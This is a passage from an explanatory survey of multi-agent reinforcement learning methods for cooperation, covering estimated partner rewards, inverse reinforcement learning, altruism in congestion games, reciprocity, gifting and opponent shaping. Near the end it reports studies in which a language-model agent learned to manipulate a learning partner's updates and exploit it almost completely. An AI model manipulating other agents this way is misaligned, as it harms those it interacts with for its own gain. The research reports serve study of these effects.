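This is the self-referenced estimate of agent j's reward. An agent that spends all its time cleaning could forget the reward for eating an apple, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and continues to train the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps to give the model time to learn.

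The agent adds up its estimates in the same fading running sums that Hughes and colleagues used for true rewards. In some versions it also adds a look-ahead, which credits agent j with what it is likely to earn next:

zᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + [(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)] × γVᵢ(oⱼ′).

Vᵢ is agent i's critic, a network that estimates the return agent i would get from a given observation. The fraction puts this estimate on the same scale as the running sum. For example, if γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.95, an agent that eats an apple on every step has a running sum near 20 and a future return near 100, and the fraction, 0.2, scales the return down to about 20.

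### In the reward or in the policy update

An agent can use these estimates to add the social term to its reward, as the methods in earlier sections do, which changes both its policy and what its critic learns. Or it can use them only in the policy update, without changing its reward or critic.

In a policy-gradient algorithm, each action becomes more or less likely according to its advantage, a measure of how much better things went than the critic expected. Mohamed and colleagues compute a similar score for each other agent from

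δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ − Vᵢ(oⱼ) + γVᵢ(oⱼ′),

adding later values with declining weights. For a plain bonus on the others' success, agent i adds a multiple of their average score to its own advantage. An action then becomes more likely if the others did better than expected after it.

Inequity aversion works differently in the policy update. When an agent is ahead of another, the update gives less weight to its own score and more to the other agent's, but it does not penalize the agent for being ahead. Groups trained with this version never opened the door in Escape Room, the first of the study's three games.

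### Results against true-reward learners

In Escape Room, each agent chooses on every step to stay, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever receives a reward of −1. If at least half the agents pull it on the same step, the door opens and every agent standing there receives 10. The highest total reward for five agents is 17, when three pull the lever and two leave through the door. The study also used Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven.

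The table gives averages over eight runs. Mohamed and colleagues had chosen the settings for high collective return in separate tuning runs. All agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. SVO here means Mohamed and colleagues' version, which works like a mixed reward.

| Social term and source of rewards | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest total | Harvest, poorest agent |
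|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain PPO) | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 27.9 |
| plain bonus, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| plain bonus, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| SVO, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3.2 |
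| SVO, estimates in the policy update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24.4 |

In Escape Room, an agent that has left through the door can learn from its own reward that leaving is worth 10, and predict the same reward when another agent leaves. If nobody pulls the lever, nobody leaves, and the reward model has no examples to learn from. The groups stayed at zero when the reward included the plain bonus without look-ahead. The look-ahead can start cooperation because the critic assigns higher values to some positions than to others before any agent has reached the door.

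In Cleanup, self-referenced learners with inequity aversion produced more than those using true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards hindered learning because running sums of past rewards make cleaners look worse off than they are. With a strong penalty on being ahead, the true-reward learners stopped eating, so tuning led to a weak penalty.

However, only the self-referenced learners in the table had the look-ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward source. The look-ahead roughly doubled their return, so without it their return was lower than that of the true-reward learners. With seven agents, self-referenced learners without the look-ahead did get a higher return than true-reward learners, 1,069 to 345, but their weight on being ahead was 0.1 and the true-reward learners' was 0.03. Some of that gap may come from tuning, which used only three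 runs per setting.

True rewards helped most in Harvest. Self-referenced agents with the plain bonus still produced about twice as much as plain PPO and ate their apples about four times later in the episode on average. When an agent strips a patch, its critic lowers its estimate of the other agents' future rewards, so the action that stripped the patch gets less credit. But the reward model was weaker in this game. It relied on image features that the policy had learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point penalty for being hit by the beam dominated the reward model's training.

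In Harvest, true-reward inequity aversion averaged −1,935, with a 95 per cent interval of ±4,576. The interval would be that wide if one run in eight had ended near −15,500 and the rest near zero, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else's. These agents earned 302 in total, with 31 for the poorest, both better than plain PPO. A modest improvement over plain PPO in Harvest is therefore weak evidence that a social term is working.

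### Who does the work

True-reward learners with the plain bonus had the highest collective return in Cleanup, producing 1,530 apples, but they divided the return very unevenly. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning.

With estimates in the policy update, the poorest agent earned 83, but the two poorest still did 89 per cent of the cleaning. Only inequity aversion with the look-ahead spread the cleaning more evenly. Each agent took about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. This group produced about 12 per cent less than the most productive one, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

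Hiding the true rewards did not by itself make the division fairer. With the plain bonus in the reward instead of the policy update, self-referenced agents produced 1,512 apples and again left the poorest with nothing.

In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. To spread the penalty around, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. With five inequity-averse agents, the worst-off agent then gained 1.3 per episode on average instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

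The total fell because the agents did not coordinate. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35. At that rate, exactly three of five agents choosing independently would pull with a probability of 0.18, which matches the observed frequency. In a related test, replacing the private ledgers with one shared record of true returns made almost no difference. The agents needed a way to agree on whose turn it was, which better knowledge of one another's rewards did not provide.

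### Smaller views and larger groups

In the main experiments every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view in Cleanup and Harvest to a 15×15 window, so it had to judge the situation of another agent in a part of the map it might never have seen. Each agent still received the others' observations during training.

Agents with the plain bonus in the policy update produced about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, as many as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. Agents that learned from true rewards and had memory produced 2,196, but the poorest agent got nothing. In Harvest, the self-referenced agents without memory produced 646 apples, compared with 187 for plain PPO.

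Inequity aversion with the look-ahead, the fairest method with the full view, produced no apples in Cleanup when the agents had no memory. The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating with the true rewards at 0.98 or higher. The look-ahead caused the failure, since removing it raised production to 111 apples, and adding it to agents that learned from the true rewards lowered theirs from 573 to zero. The critic misjudged the unfamiliar windows, and the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

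Group size affects the two uses of the estimate differently. In the policy update, the agent averages its scores for the other N − 1 agents, so each score counts for less as the group grows. The table shows Escape Room results for the plain bonus used this way and for all 16 self-referenced variants the study tried.

| Agents | Share of best possible return, plain bonus in policy update | Variants reaching 90% of the best return |
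|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 7 of 16 |
| 3 | 69% | 3 of 16 |
| 5 | 93% | 3 of 16 |
| 7 | 82% | 2 of 16 |
| 10 | 69% | 2 of 16 |
| 12 | 0% | 2 of 16 |

Adding inequity aversion to the reward reached the best return at every group size from three agents to twelve. A designer without true rewards could therefore solve the game at each size, but only with a few of the variants. In Harvest with nine agents, nearly every learner with a social term collapsed, whether it used true rewards or estimates, and the five worst averages ran from −1,720 to −12,818. Computation also grows with the square of the group size, because every agent evaluates every other agent's experience on each step.

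### When two agents value apples double

Projection assumes that the same events are worth the same to everyone. Mohamed and colleagues broke this assumption in Cleanup by giving two of the five agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. An agent that earns 1 point per apple then estimates an apple's worth to those two at half its true value. With a mixed reward and α = 0.2, this error would reduce the effective weight on the other's reward to 0.11.

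The self-referenced learners still had fairer outcomes than the true-reward learners. Their poorest agent earned 101 with the plain bonus, 224 with inequity aversion and 121 with SVO, compared with 1, 117 and 16 for the poorest true-reward learner. With every method, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much.

This is weaker support for projection than it appears, because the learners with access to true rewards did not act on the difference in value either. The test therefore could not show how much ignoring the difference hurts. Mohamed and colleagues note that a real test would need a social term that responds to the difference, such as inequity aversion on true rewards with a strong penalty for being ahead. The change was also mild, because apples still rewarded every agent. If another agent's rewards come from events that never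 reward the learner, a model of the learner's own reward cannot detect them.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

To help a partner whose goals differ from its own, an agent has to learn those goals from what the partner does. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) describes an early version of this idea. Its agent tried to maximise the sum of its own and its partner's rewards without seeing the partner's. The agent repeated one action in a given state for some time, counted how often that state recurred, and then did the same with its other actions. If the state recurred more often under one action, the agent took this as a sign that its partner liked the result and was steering back towards it.

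In small simulated worlds, the partner earned almost as much as when the agent received the partner's reward directly. The method only works if the partner notices what the agent does and can influence what happens in response, so the counts couldn't be used to infer what a cat wandering at random wants.

Later methods apply inverse reinforcement learning to a partner whose policy is fixed. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first train a network to predict the partner's actions and treat its outputs as the partner's action values, Q. They then recover the reward for each step from

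R(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ max Q(x′, a′)

and express it as a weighted sum of known events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. To put the two agents on a common scale, they multiply the partner's weights by a constant so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's.

Their method, called Sympathy, also varies how selfish the agent is. The weight on its own reward, s = 1 − α, depends on the situation:

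s = 1/(1 + e^(−cρ)).

Here ρ compares the two agents' prospects after an action. It is positive if the partner would be better off than the learner and negative if the partner would be worse off. The constant c sets how strongly the agent reacts. In a version of Pacman with one ghost as the partner, s averaged 0.27 for actions in which Pacman harmed the ghost and 0.86 for those in which Pacman died. Senadeera and colleagues found that their agent harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games, perhaps because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler strategy.

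The inferred rewards were much less convincing than the behaviour. In a grid game where the partner was locked in a room, the method assigned 10.8 to opening the door and only 1.2 to the pellets the partner was trying to reach. When just one of the partner's pellets was behind the door, the method assigned −2.3 to opening it. In the smallest Pacman maze, it inferred that the ghost lost 257 on every step, almost as much as the 290 it lost when Pacman harmed it. This spurious penalty took up so much of the fixed total that the method assigned only 28 to killing Pacman, the ghost's actual aim.

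These methods assume that the partner behaves the same way whether or not anyone is learning from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is not the best way for a person to behave when working with a robot that is trying to learn what they want. The person can do better by teaching the robot, for instance by acting in ways that make the goal clearer.

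### Imagining the other's goal as one's own

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) combines inference with projection. It trains an "imagination network" to turn the partner's observation into an imagined one in which the learner would choose the action the partner took. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and sees its partner go left towards a red one. The learner would do the same if the pellet were green, so the network learns to change the pellet from red to green. The learner's own action values for the imagined observation then serve as estimates of the partner's.

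The imagination network minimises

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the partner's action) + δ × (difference between the real and imagined observations).

The second part discourages unnecessary changes, so walls stay as they are and a person can see which objects the network has replaced. The inferred rewards are on the learner's scale because they come from its own action values. But EMOTE solves the scale problem only by assuming that, for everything the learner values, the partner values something about as much. This assumption is also why it arrives at a single reward function when many would explain the same behaviour.

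In the version published in 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues replaced Sympathy's inference step with EMOTE and compared the results in four games. The figures are average rates, and the EMOTE column is for the variant that transforms observations one feature at a time.

| Game | Measure | Selfish agent | Sympathy | EMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| partner locked in a room | agent opens the door | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
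| one of the partner's pellets locked away | agent opens the door | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| both collect pellets and can harm each other | agent harms partner | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| partner only tries to harm the agent | agent harms partner | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

EMOTE did clearly better in the two middle games. In both games with harm, a button reversed which agent could hurt the other. The imagination network usually learned to flip the button's status, although no visible object represented the status. In another game with two partners, an EMOTE agent took an average of 1.88 pellets from one partner and 1.25 from the other. An agent using an ordinary inference method took 1.87 and 1.33, so EMOTE had no clear advantage.

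The analogy was weakest in the last game in the table, because the partner did not collect pellets. Harm was only slightly lower than with Sympathy, and the agent won 44% of its games, while a selfish agent won 73%. Senadeera and colleagues name two cases in which the assumption fails. If the partner's goals are more complex than the learner's, the model of the partner will be crude. If one agent collects objects while the other explores, there may be no counterpart to find. EMOTE also needs a separate imagination network for each partner.

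### Widening another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid estimating the partner's reward. They reward a helper for the amount of choice that its partner, called the leader, has. The simplest measure is the number of different states the leader can reach in n steps. A second measure also takes account of how likely each state is:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the leader is in state x after n steps if it follows its own policy. This quantity, the entropy, is highest when many states are equally likely. The calculation holds the helper's own actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could raise its reward just by moving about at random. For larger games, they use the entropy of the leader's next action alone.

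The method relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from many of the same things. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most reward functions keeps more future states available. But this may not hold for the particular leader the agent is helping.

In the foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a randomly acting partner, the leader had 19 per cent of the maximum choice and earned 4 per cent of the maximum reward. With a cooperative partner, the figures were 55 and 94 per cent. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice helped about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward.

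In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from a team of pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers trained on the leader's choice than when they trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because choice changed at every step, whereas the reward signalled a problem only after a catch.

In both games, the helpers' reward came directly from the leader's policy. The helpers did not know the leader's goal, but the training procedure had access to its action probabilities. Outside a simulator, the helpers would have to estimate these probabilities from observation.

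The method can also fail when the leader's goal is in a place with few options. In one test, the leader could reach an apple at the end of a corridor without help, but some helpers blocked the entrance. A leader in a dead end has little choice, so keeping it out raised the helper's reward. This happened when the helper measured choice only a few steps ahead but gave later rewards a high weight. When it measured choice over a longer horizon, with the same weight on later rewards, it stayed out of the way. In a separate test with these settings, it also held open a door that the leader needed to pass through.

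A related method rewards a helper for the leader's empowerment, meaning how much the leader's actions can affect its own future. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran an earlier version of this method on the same two tests. Of the horizons they tried, the helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps and avoided blocking the corridor only with a horizon of 1, so none worked in both tests. The method also needed access to the simulator.

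Measuring choice by the entropy of the leader's next action could also reward a helper for keeping the leader undecided. If the leader is equally likely to make any of four moves, the entropy is 2 bits. If it is 97 per cent likely to make one of them and 1 per cent likely to make each of the others, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. A leader with a clear goal can therefore score lower than an undecided one.

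In all these experiments, the helper had no task of its own, except that in tag it had to stay within the boundaries. A designer who also wanted it to pursue its own goal would have to decide how to weigh one bit of the leader's choice against the helper's own reward, which is again the problem of finding a common scale.

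## Selfish partners, and cases where caring makes things worse

An agent that knows its partner's reward exactly can still do badly by caring about it. A selfish partner may take everything the agent gives up and return nothing. In some games, a group of agents that all care about one another can do worse than a selfish group.

### One cooperates and the other defects

Suppose one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma trains on a mixed reward with α of at least 0.4, and its partner is selfish. The partner defects, but the agent still cooperates, because at this weight cooperating is its best choice even against a defector. The agent gets a game reward of 0, and its partner gets 5.

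More training does not correct this, because at α = 0.4 the agent's mixed reward for this outcome is 2, twice what it gets from mutual defection. The collective return is also higher than under mutual defection, at 5 instead of 2. The problem is visible only in the agent's own game reward, which is 0 instead of 1.

A smaller weight doesn't help in this game. Below 0.2 the agent always defects, and between 0.2 and 0.4 it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. A smaller weight can work in some other Prisoner's Dilemmas. If mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector still gets 5 and its partner 0, an agent with α between 0.2 and 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. But that range depends on the payoffs, so the designer would have to know them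 in advance.

An agent that puts a fixed weight on its partner's reward values each point the same however the partner earned it, so it has no reason to treat a partner that cheats differently from one that helps. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) raises this objection against several social terms, including inequity aversion, and it applies to the "guilty" agents of Hughes and colleagues, which are averse only to being ahead. Aversion to being behind is a partial exception because it gives an agent a reason to fine a richer rival, but that reason depends on who is ahead rather than on who defected.

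Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much a cooperative agent loses to a selfish partner in a game called Coins. Two agents move on a five-by-five board where coins in each agent's colour appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two cooperative agents, each trained on the sum of both rewards, averaged 68 points each, while two selfish agents averaged 2. Against a selfish partner, a cooperative agent averaged 58 points less than a selfish agent did. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed cooperator learned to exploit it.

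### When everyone cares

Now suppose two agents split the cost of any facility they both use. One facility costs 1 and another costs 3, and both agents are using the expensive one, so each pays 1.5. A selfish agent would switch to the cheaper one, because it would pay only 1 there. Its partner would then have to pay 3 alone, so it would switch too, and each would pay 0.5.

If both agents have α above 0.25, neither leaves first, because leaving would lower its own cost by 0.5 but raise its partner's by 1.5. Their total cost therefore stays at 3 when it could be 1. This is a small version of an example in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011).

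The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the players could achieve together, so a value of 1 means every equilibrium is optimal. For a class of games, it is the highest value for any game in the class. Both totals use the players' actual costs, before any social term is added.

Much of the theory concerns linear congestion games. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the number of users. For selfish players the price of anarchy is 5/2. If each player instead minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the sum of everyone else's, the price of anarchy becomes

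(5 − α)/(2 − α) for α up to 0.5, and (2 − α)/(1 − α) above that.

It rises from 2.5 to 3 at α = 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives the result in this form and credits it to Caragiannis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues apply their weight to the whole group's cost, including the player's own, so their "complete altruism" is α = 0.5 here.

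They also give a three-player game that reaches the limit exactly. In the version for α = 0.5, each player is a driver who can take either a direct route, made up of one narrow road and one wide road, or a detour over both of the other drivers' narrow roads and one of their wide roads. Each driver on a road adds 2 to the delay there if it is narrow and 1 if it is wide.

| Choices | First driver's cost | Second driver's cost | Third driver's cost | Total |
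|---|---|---|---|---|
| all take direct routes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| all take detours | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| only the first takes its direct route | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |

If all three drivers start on detours, a selfish first driver returns to its direct route because doing so saves it 1. The second then saves 4 by returning and the third saves 7, so selfish drivers reach the best outcome. A driver with α = 0.5 has no reason to return first, because its return would add exactly as much to the third driver's delay as it would save itself. If each driver added 1.9 to the delay on a narrow road instead of 2, a driver returning alone would raise the total delay by 0.1. Drivers with α = 0.5 would then prefer to stay on their detours, where the total delay is almost three times the lowest possible.

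Switching to a better route often disturbs other people before it helps them. A selfish player ignores the disturbance, while a caring player may let it block a change that would pay off once others followed. The effect depends on the type of game, as these worst-case values show:

| Type of game | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.71 | 3 |
| cost sharing, two players | 2 | 3 | no limit |
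| utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| linear congestion, one resource each from a common list | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1 |

In utility games, players choose resources that add to the group's welfare with diminishing returns, and each player receives at least what it adds. In the last type of game, caring helps because a player can relieve a crowded resource by moving to an emptier one. But the price of anarchy rises again above α = 0.5 and passes its value for selfish players at 0.7. The improvement also requires players to choose definite resources rather than randomize. When m players each pick one of m identical resources at random, they are in equilibrium at every weight up to 0.5, but their expected total cost is 2m − 1, although a total of m is possible.

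These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, so they don't predict the outcome of a typical game. The best equilibrium improves with caring. In linear congestion games, its cost is at most 2(1 − α) times the lowest possible for α up to 0.5, where the best equilibrium is optimal. Caring can therefore widen the gap between the best and worst stable outcomes, which makes the agents' starting point more important. Chen and colleagues also show that the limits for the first three types in the table apply to the average play of learners that, in the long run, do at least as well as their best fixed choice would have done. Such learners may still reach the bad equilibria.

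Caring more about some players than others can make matters worse. Bilò proves that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games can reach 17/3, or about 5.7, even if nobody cares more about others than about themselves. It can reach this value when players weigh their friends' costs equally with their own and ignore strangers' costs. If the caring is not mutual, some three-player games have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

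### Some drivers care and others do not

A designer often controls only some of the agents, such as one company's self-driving cars. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study traffic with so many drivers that no single one has a noticeable effect. Their altruistic drivers count the delay they add for others as fully as their own, which corresponds to α = 0.5. If everyone drives this way, total travel time is as low as it can be. The trap with three drivers doesn't arise, because each driver is too small a part of the traffic. But when altruistic and selfish drivers mix, total travel time can be higher than if all were selfish.

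In one of their examples, two units of traffic cross a small network. The following travel times reproduce their totals. The first half of the trip uses either road A, whose travel time equals the amount of traffic on it, or road B, which always takes 1. The second half uses either road C, which always takes 1, or road D, whose travel time also equals its traffic. Drivers cannot turn from B onto C. A bypass covers the whole trip and always takes 3.

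If everyone is selfish, half the drivers take roads A and C, the other half take B and D, and every trip takes 2, for a total of 4. Now suppose half the drivers become altruistic and count both their own delay and the delay they add for others. With one unit of traffic on road A, they count its delay as 2 instead of 1. The route over A and C then counts as 3, no better than the empty bypass, and they take the bypass. The selfish drivers all take A and D, which keeps those roads as busy as before. Their trips still take 2, but the altruists' trips take 3, and the total rises to 5.

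The altruists' sacrifice helps nobody. They are indifferent between the routes, so they might also have stayed where they were. But if the bypass took 2.9, they would strictly prefer it, and the total would be 4.9. Opening the turn from B onto C removes the problem, because the altruists can then use two roads that never get congested, for a travel time of 2, and the total stays at 4.

Unequal access to roads can do more damage. In a second example, one road always takes 1 + d, another takes x^d when x units of traffic use it, and a third always takes 1. Half the drivers cannot use the third road. When all are selfish, that half takes the second road, the rest take the third, and the total is 2. If the restricted drivers become altruistic, they count the second road as 1 + d and move to the first. Selfish drivers take their place, and the total becomes 2 + d, which grows without limit as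 d increases.

Hill and Brown prove that neither problem can occur under three conditions. The network must consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side, drivers must be free to use every route in it, and selfish and altruistic drivers must have the same access. Replacing selfish drivers with altruistic ones then never raises total travel time, however few altruistic drivers there are. The proof covers one origin, one destination and drivers who are either selfish or fully altruistic, so it does not cover weights in between.

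### Cooperation that depends on the partner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic answer to a selfish partner is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move. In a Markov game no single action counts as defection, so Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version that judges actions by their consequences:

1. Before play, the designer trains one pair of policies on the sum of both agents' rewards and another pair on each agent's own reward.
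2. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy. After each action by its partner, it simulates the rest of the game twice, once from that action and once from the cooperative one, to estimate how much the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for k steps, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the debit and returns to cooperation.

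Compared with mutual cooperation, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. Two rounds of punishment therefore make defecting unprofitable. A partner that always defects would get 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. The agent would average 0.67, a little less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, because it cooperates again every third round. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lengthening the punishment each time to limit this loss.

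The social term still has a role, because it trains the cooperative policy. The decision to use that policy now depends on the partner. In Coins, this made a large difference:

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Loss to a selfish partner | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| conditional | 63 | 16 | 33 |

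The loss is relative to what a selfish agent would score against the same partner. Only the conditional agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. A selfish agent that trained against it learned to cooperate, and both earned more reward. A variant of Pong gave a similar pattern of scores, although Lerer and Peysakhovich could not get stable results when training a new partner in that game.

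An agent using this method needs a simulator of the game, its partner's reward function and a settled definition of cooperation, but it doesn't need to know how the partner learns. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies divide the rewards in the same way, and note that a designer could train the cooperative policy on a different goal. A designer could abuse this by defining cooperation as a division that favours their own agent, which would then punish its partner for refusing that division.

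Zhou and colleagues put the partner's conduct into the reward itself. Their agents, called Reciprocators, measure the influence of each action as the difference between the return that another agent can now expect and the return it could expect on average over the actions that might have been taken instead. A Reciprocator keeps a balance, adding its partner's influence on it and subtracting its own influence on its partner. At each step it receives its game reward plus

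(balance so far) × (influence of its current action on the partner).

This works like a mixed reward whose weight changes sign. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have been equally likely to cooperate or defect, and then the Reciprocator cooperates and the partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an expected 1.5, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of an expected 3, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is 2. The balance is therefore −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the partner defects again, the Reciprocator would give it 2 more than average by cooperating and 2 less by defecting. Multiplying by the balance gives an extra reward of −7 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. After a favour, the signs would reverse.

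In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player about −1 per round and mutual defection about −2, two ordinary selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a Reciprocator played with a selfish learner, they averaged −1.03 and −1.06, respectively. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect mainly their own coins and earned about 8 each per 32 steps. Earlier published results for another method, which models its partner's learning, were about 2.

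Reciprocators need to observe their partner's actions and rewards, but not its learning rule. They can also temporarily exploit their partner. Once a selfish learner cooperates predictably, its actions no longer differ from the average, so its measured influence falls to zero and the extra reward fades. The Reciprocator then starts to defect, its partner responds by defecting more often, and the extra reward pulls it back towards cooperation. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward by hand, and they acknowledge that this may not be the best balance with the game reward.

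### Gifts

Another approach leaves every agent selfish but lets it give away some of its reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that gifting cannot solve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the others do, an agent is better off keeping its reward, so nobody gives in equilibrium and the deterministic equilibria of the original game stay the same. A binding contract to exchange rewards, which the next section covers, can change those equilibria.

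Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Wang and colleagues trained pairs in the Stag Hunt from the first section, with gifts of 10 and three different payoffs for hunting alone. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended in mutual hunting.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

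The gain was smaller in groups. With a payoff of −6 for hunting alone, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent with three agents and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent with four.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to early gifts making hunting less risky. But in a one-shot game the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so gifts do not change the difference in expected reward between the two. Some of the effect may instead come from the way agents explore and then drop the extra actions. Even with the gain, roughly four runs in five still failed.

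An agent can give a gift without knowing its partner's reward function, but the environment must allow transfers and the recipient must value the gift. Wang and colleagues point out that in repeated games, an agent's policy can depend on whether it has received a gift. This could support fair exchange, but it could also let one agent demand gifts in return for cooperating.

### Influencing how the partner learns

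If the partner is still learning, an agent can try to influence what the partner learns, which is called opponent shaping. An early method, LOLA, calculates how the agent's behaviour will alter its partner's next learning step. Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method requires knowledge or a model of the partner's policy and learning rule. A later method, M-FOS, treats a long series of the partner's updates as one game and uses trial and error to learn how to steer them. It doesn't require knowledge of the learning rule, but the agent must train against the partner repeatedly from a fresh start, which few real partners would allow.

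Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, prove that existing shaping methods implicitly do something simpler, and they do it directly. In the policy update, agent i replaces its own advantage at step t, Aᵢ(t), with

Aᵢ(t) + cγMᵢ(t) × Σ Aⱼ(t),

where the sum runs over the other agents, c sets the strength of the effect, and Mᵢ(t) = γAᵢ(t − 1) + γ²Aᵢ(t − 2) + … sums up how well the interaction has gone for agent i so far. If it has gone well, actions that benefit the others become more likely. If it has gone badly, actions that harm them do. The plain bonus that Mohamed and colleagues used in the policy update has a fixed number in place of Mᵢ(t).

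Duque and colleagues report strong cooperation and resistance to exploitation in several social dilemmas. The method requires the other agents' advantages, and therefore their rewards or good estimates of those rewards. It is also designed to increase the agent's own return, so it does not guarantee a fair outcome.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies choose how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors choose which companies to fund. With the original settings, the price of anarchy was close to 1, so there was hardly a dilemma to solve. They therefore made climate spending 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then reached the highest total wealth, while spending much less on the climate than standard learners, including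 some whose investors cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental and social scores. A large fixed weight on a good cause can therefore increase spending without making the group better off.

The same issues arise when language models train against one another. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard training made them play greedily in every social dilemma tested, and used Advantage Alignment to train them for strategies that are cooperative and hard to exploit.

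An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, one small language model played five episodes of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against another that updated after each episode. The first model, the shaper, updated only after all five, so it benefited from any change it had caused in its partner. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, scoring 1 each per round, while the shaper ended with 3.96 and its partner with 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, soon cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation. When partners initially defected more often, the shaper had to cooperate for longer first, but it still exploited them almost completely.

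The shaper saw only its own rewards, the game's payoff table and a running count of both players' moves, and had no access to its partner's learning rule. Zhou and colleagues found that M-FOS exploited its partner in a similar way, earning −0.65 per round in their Prisoner's Dilemma while the ordinary learner it played against earned −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, M-FOS earned −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06, so reciprocity removed most of M-FOS's advantage. Zhou and colleagues warn that shapers could let those with more computing power take advantage of those with less.

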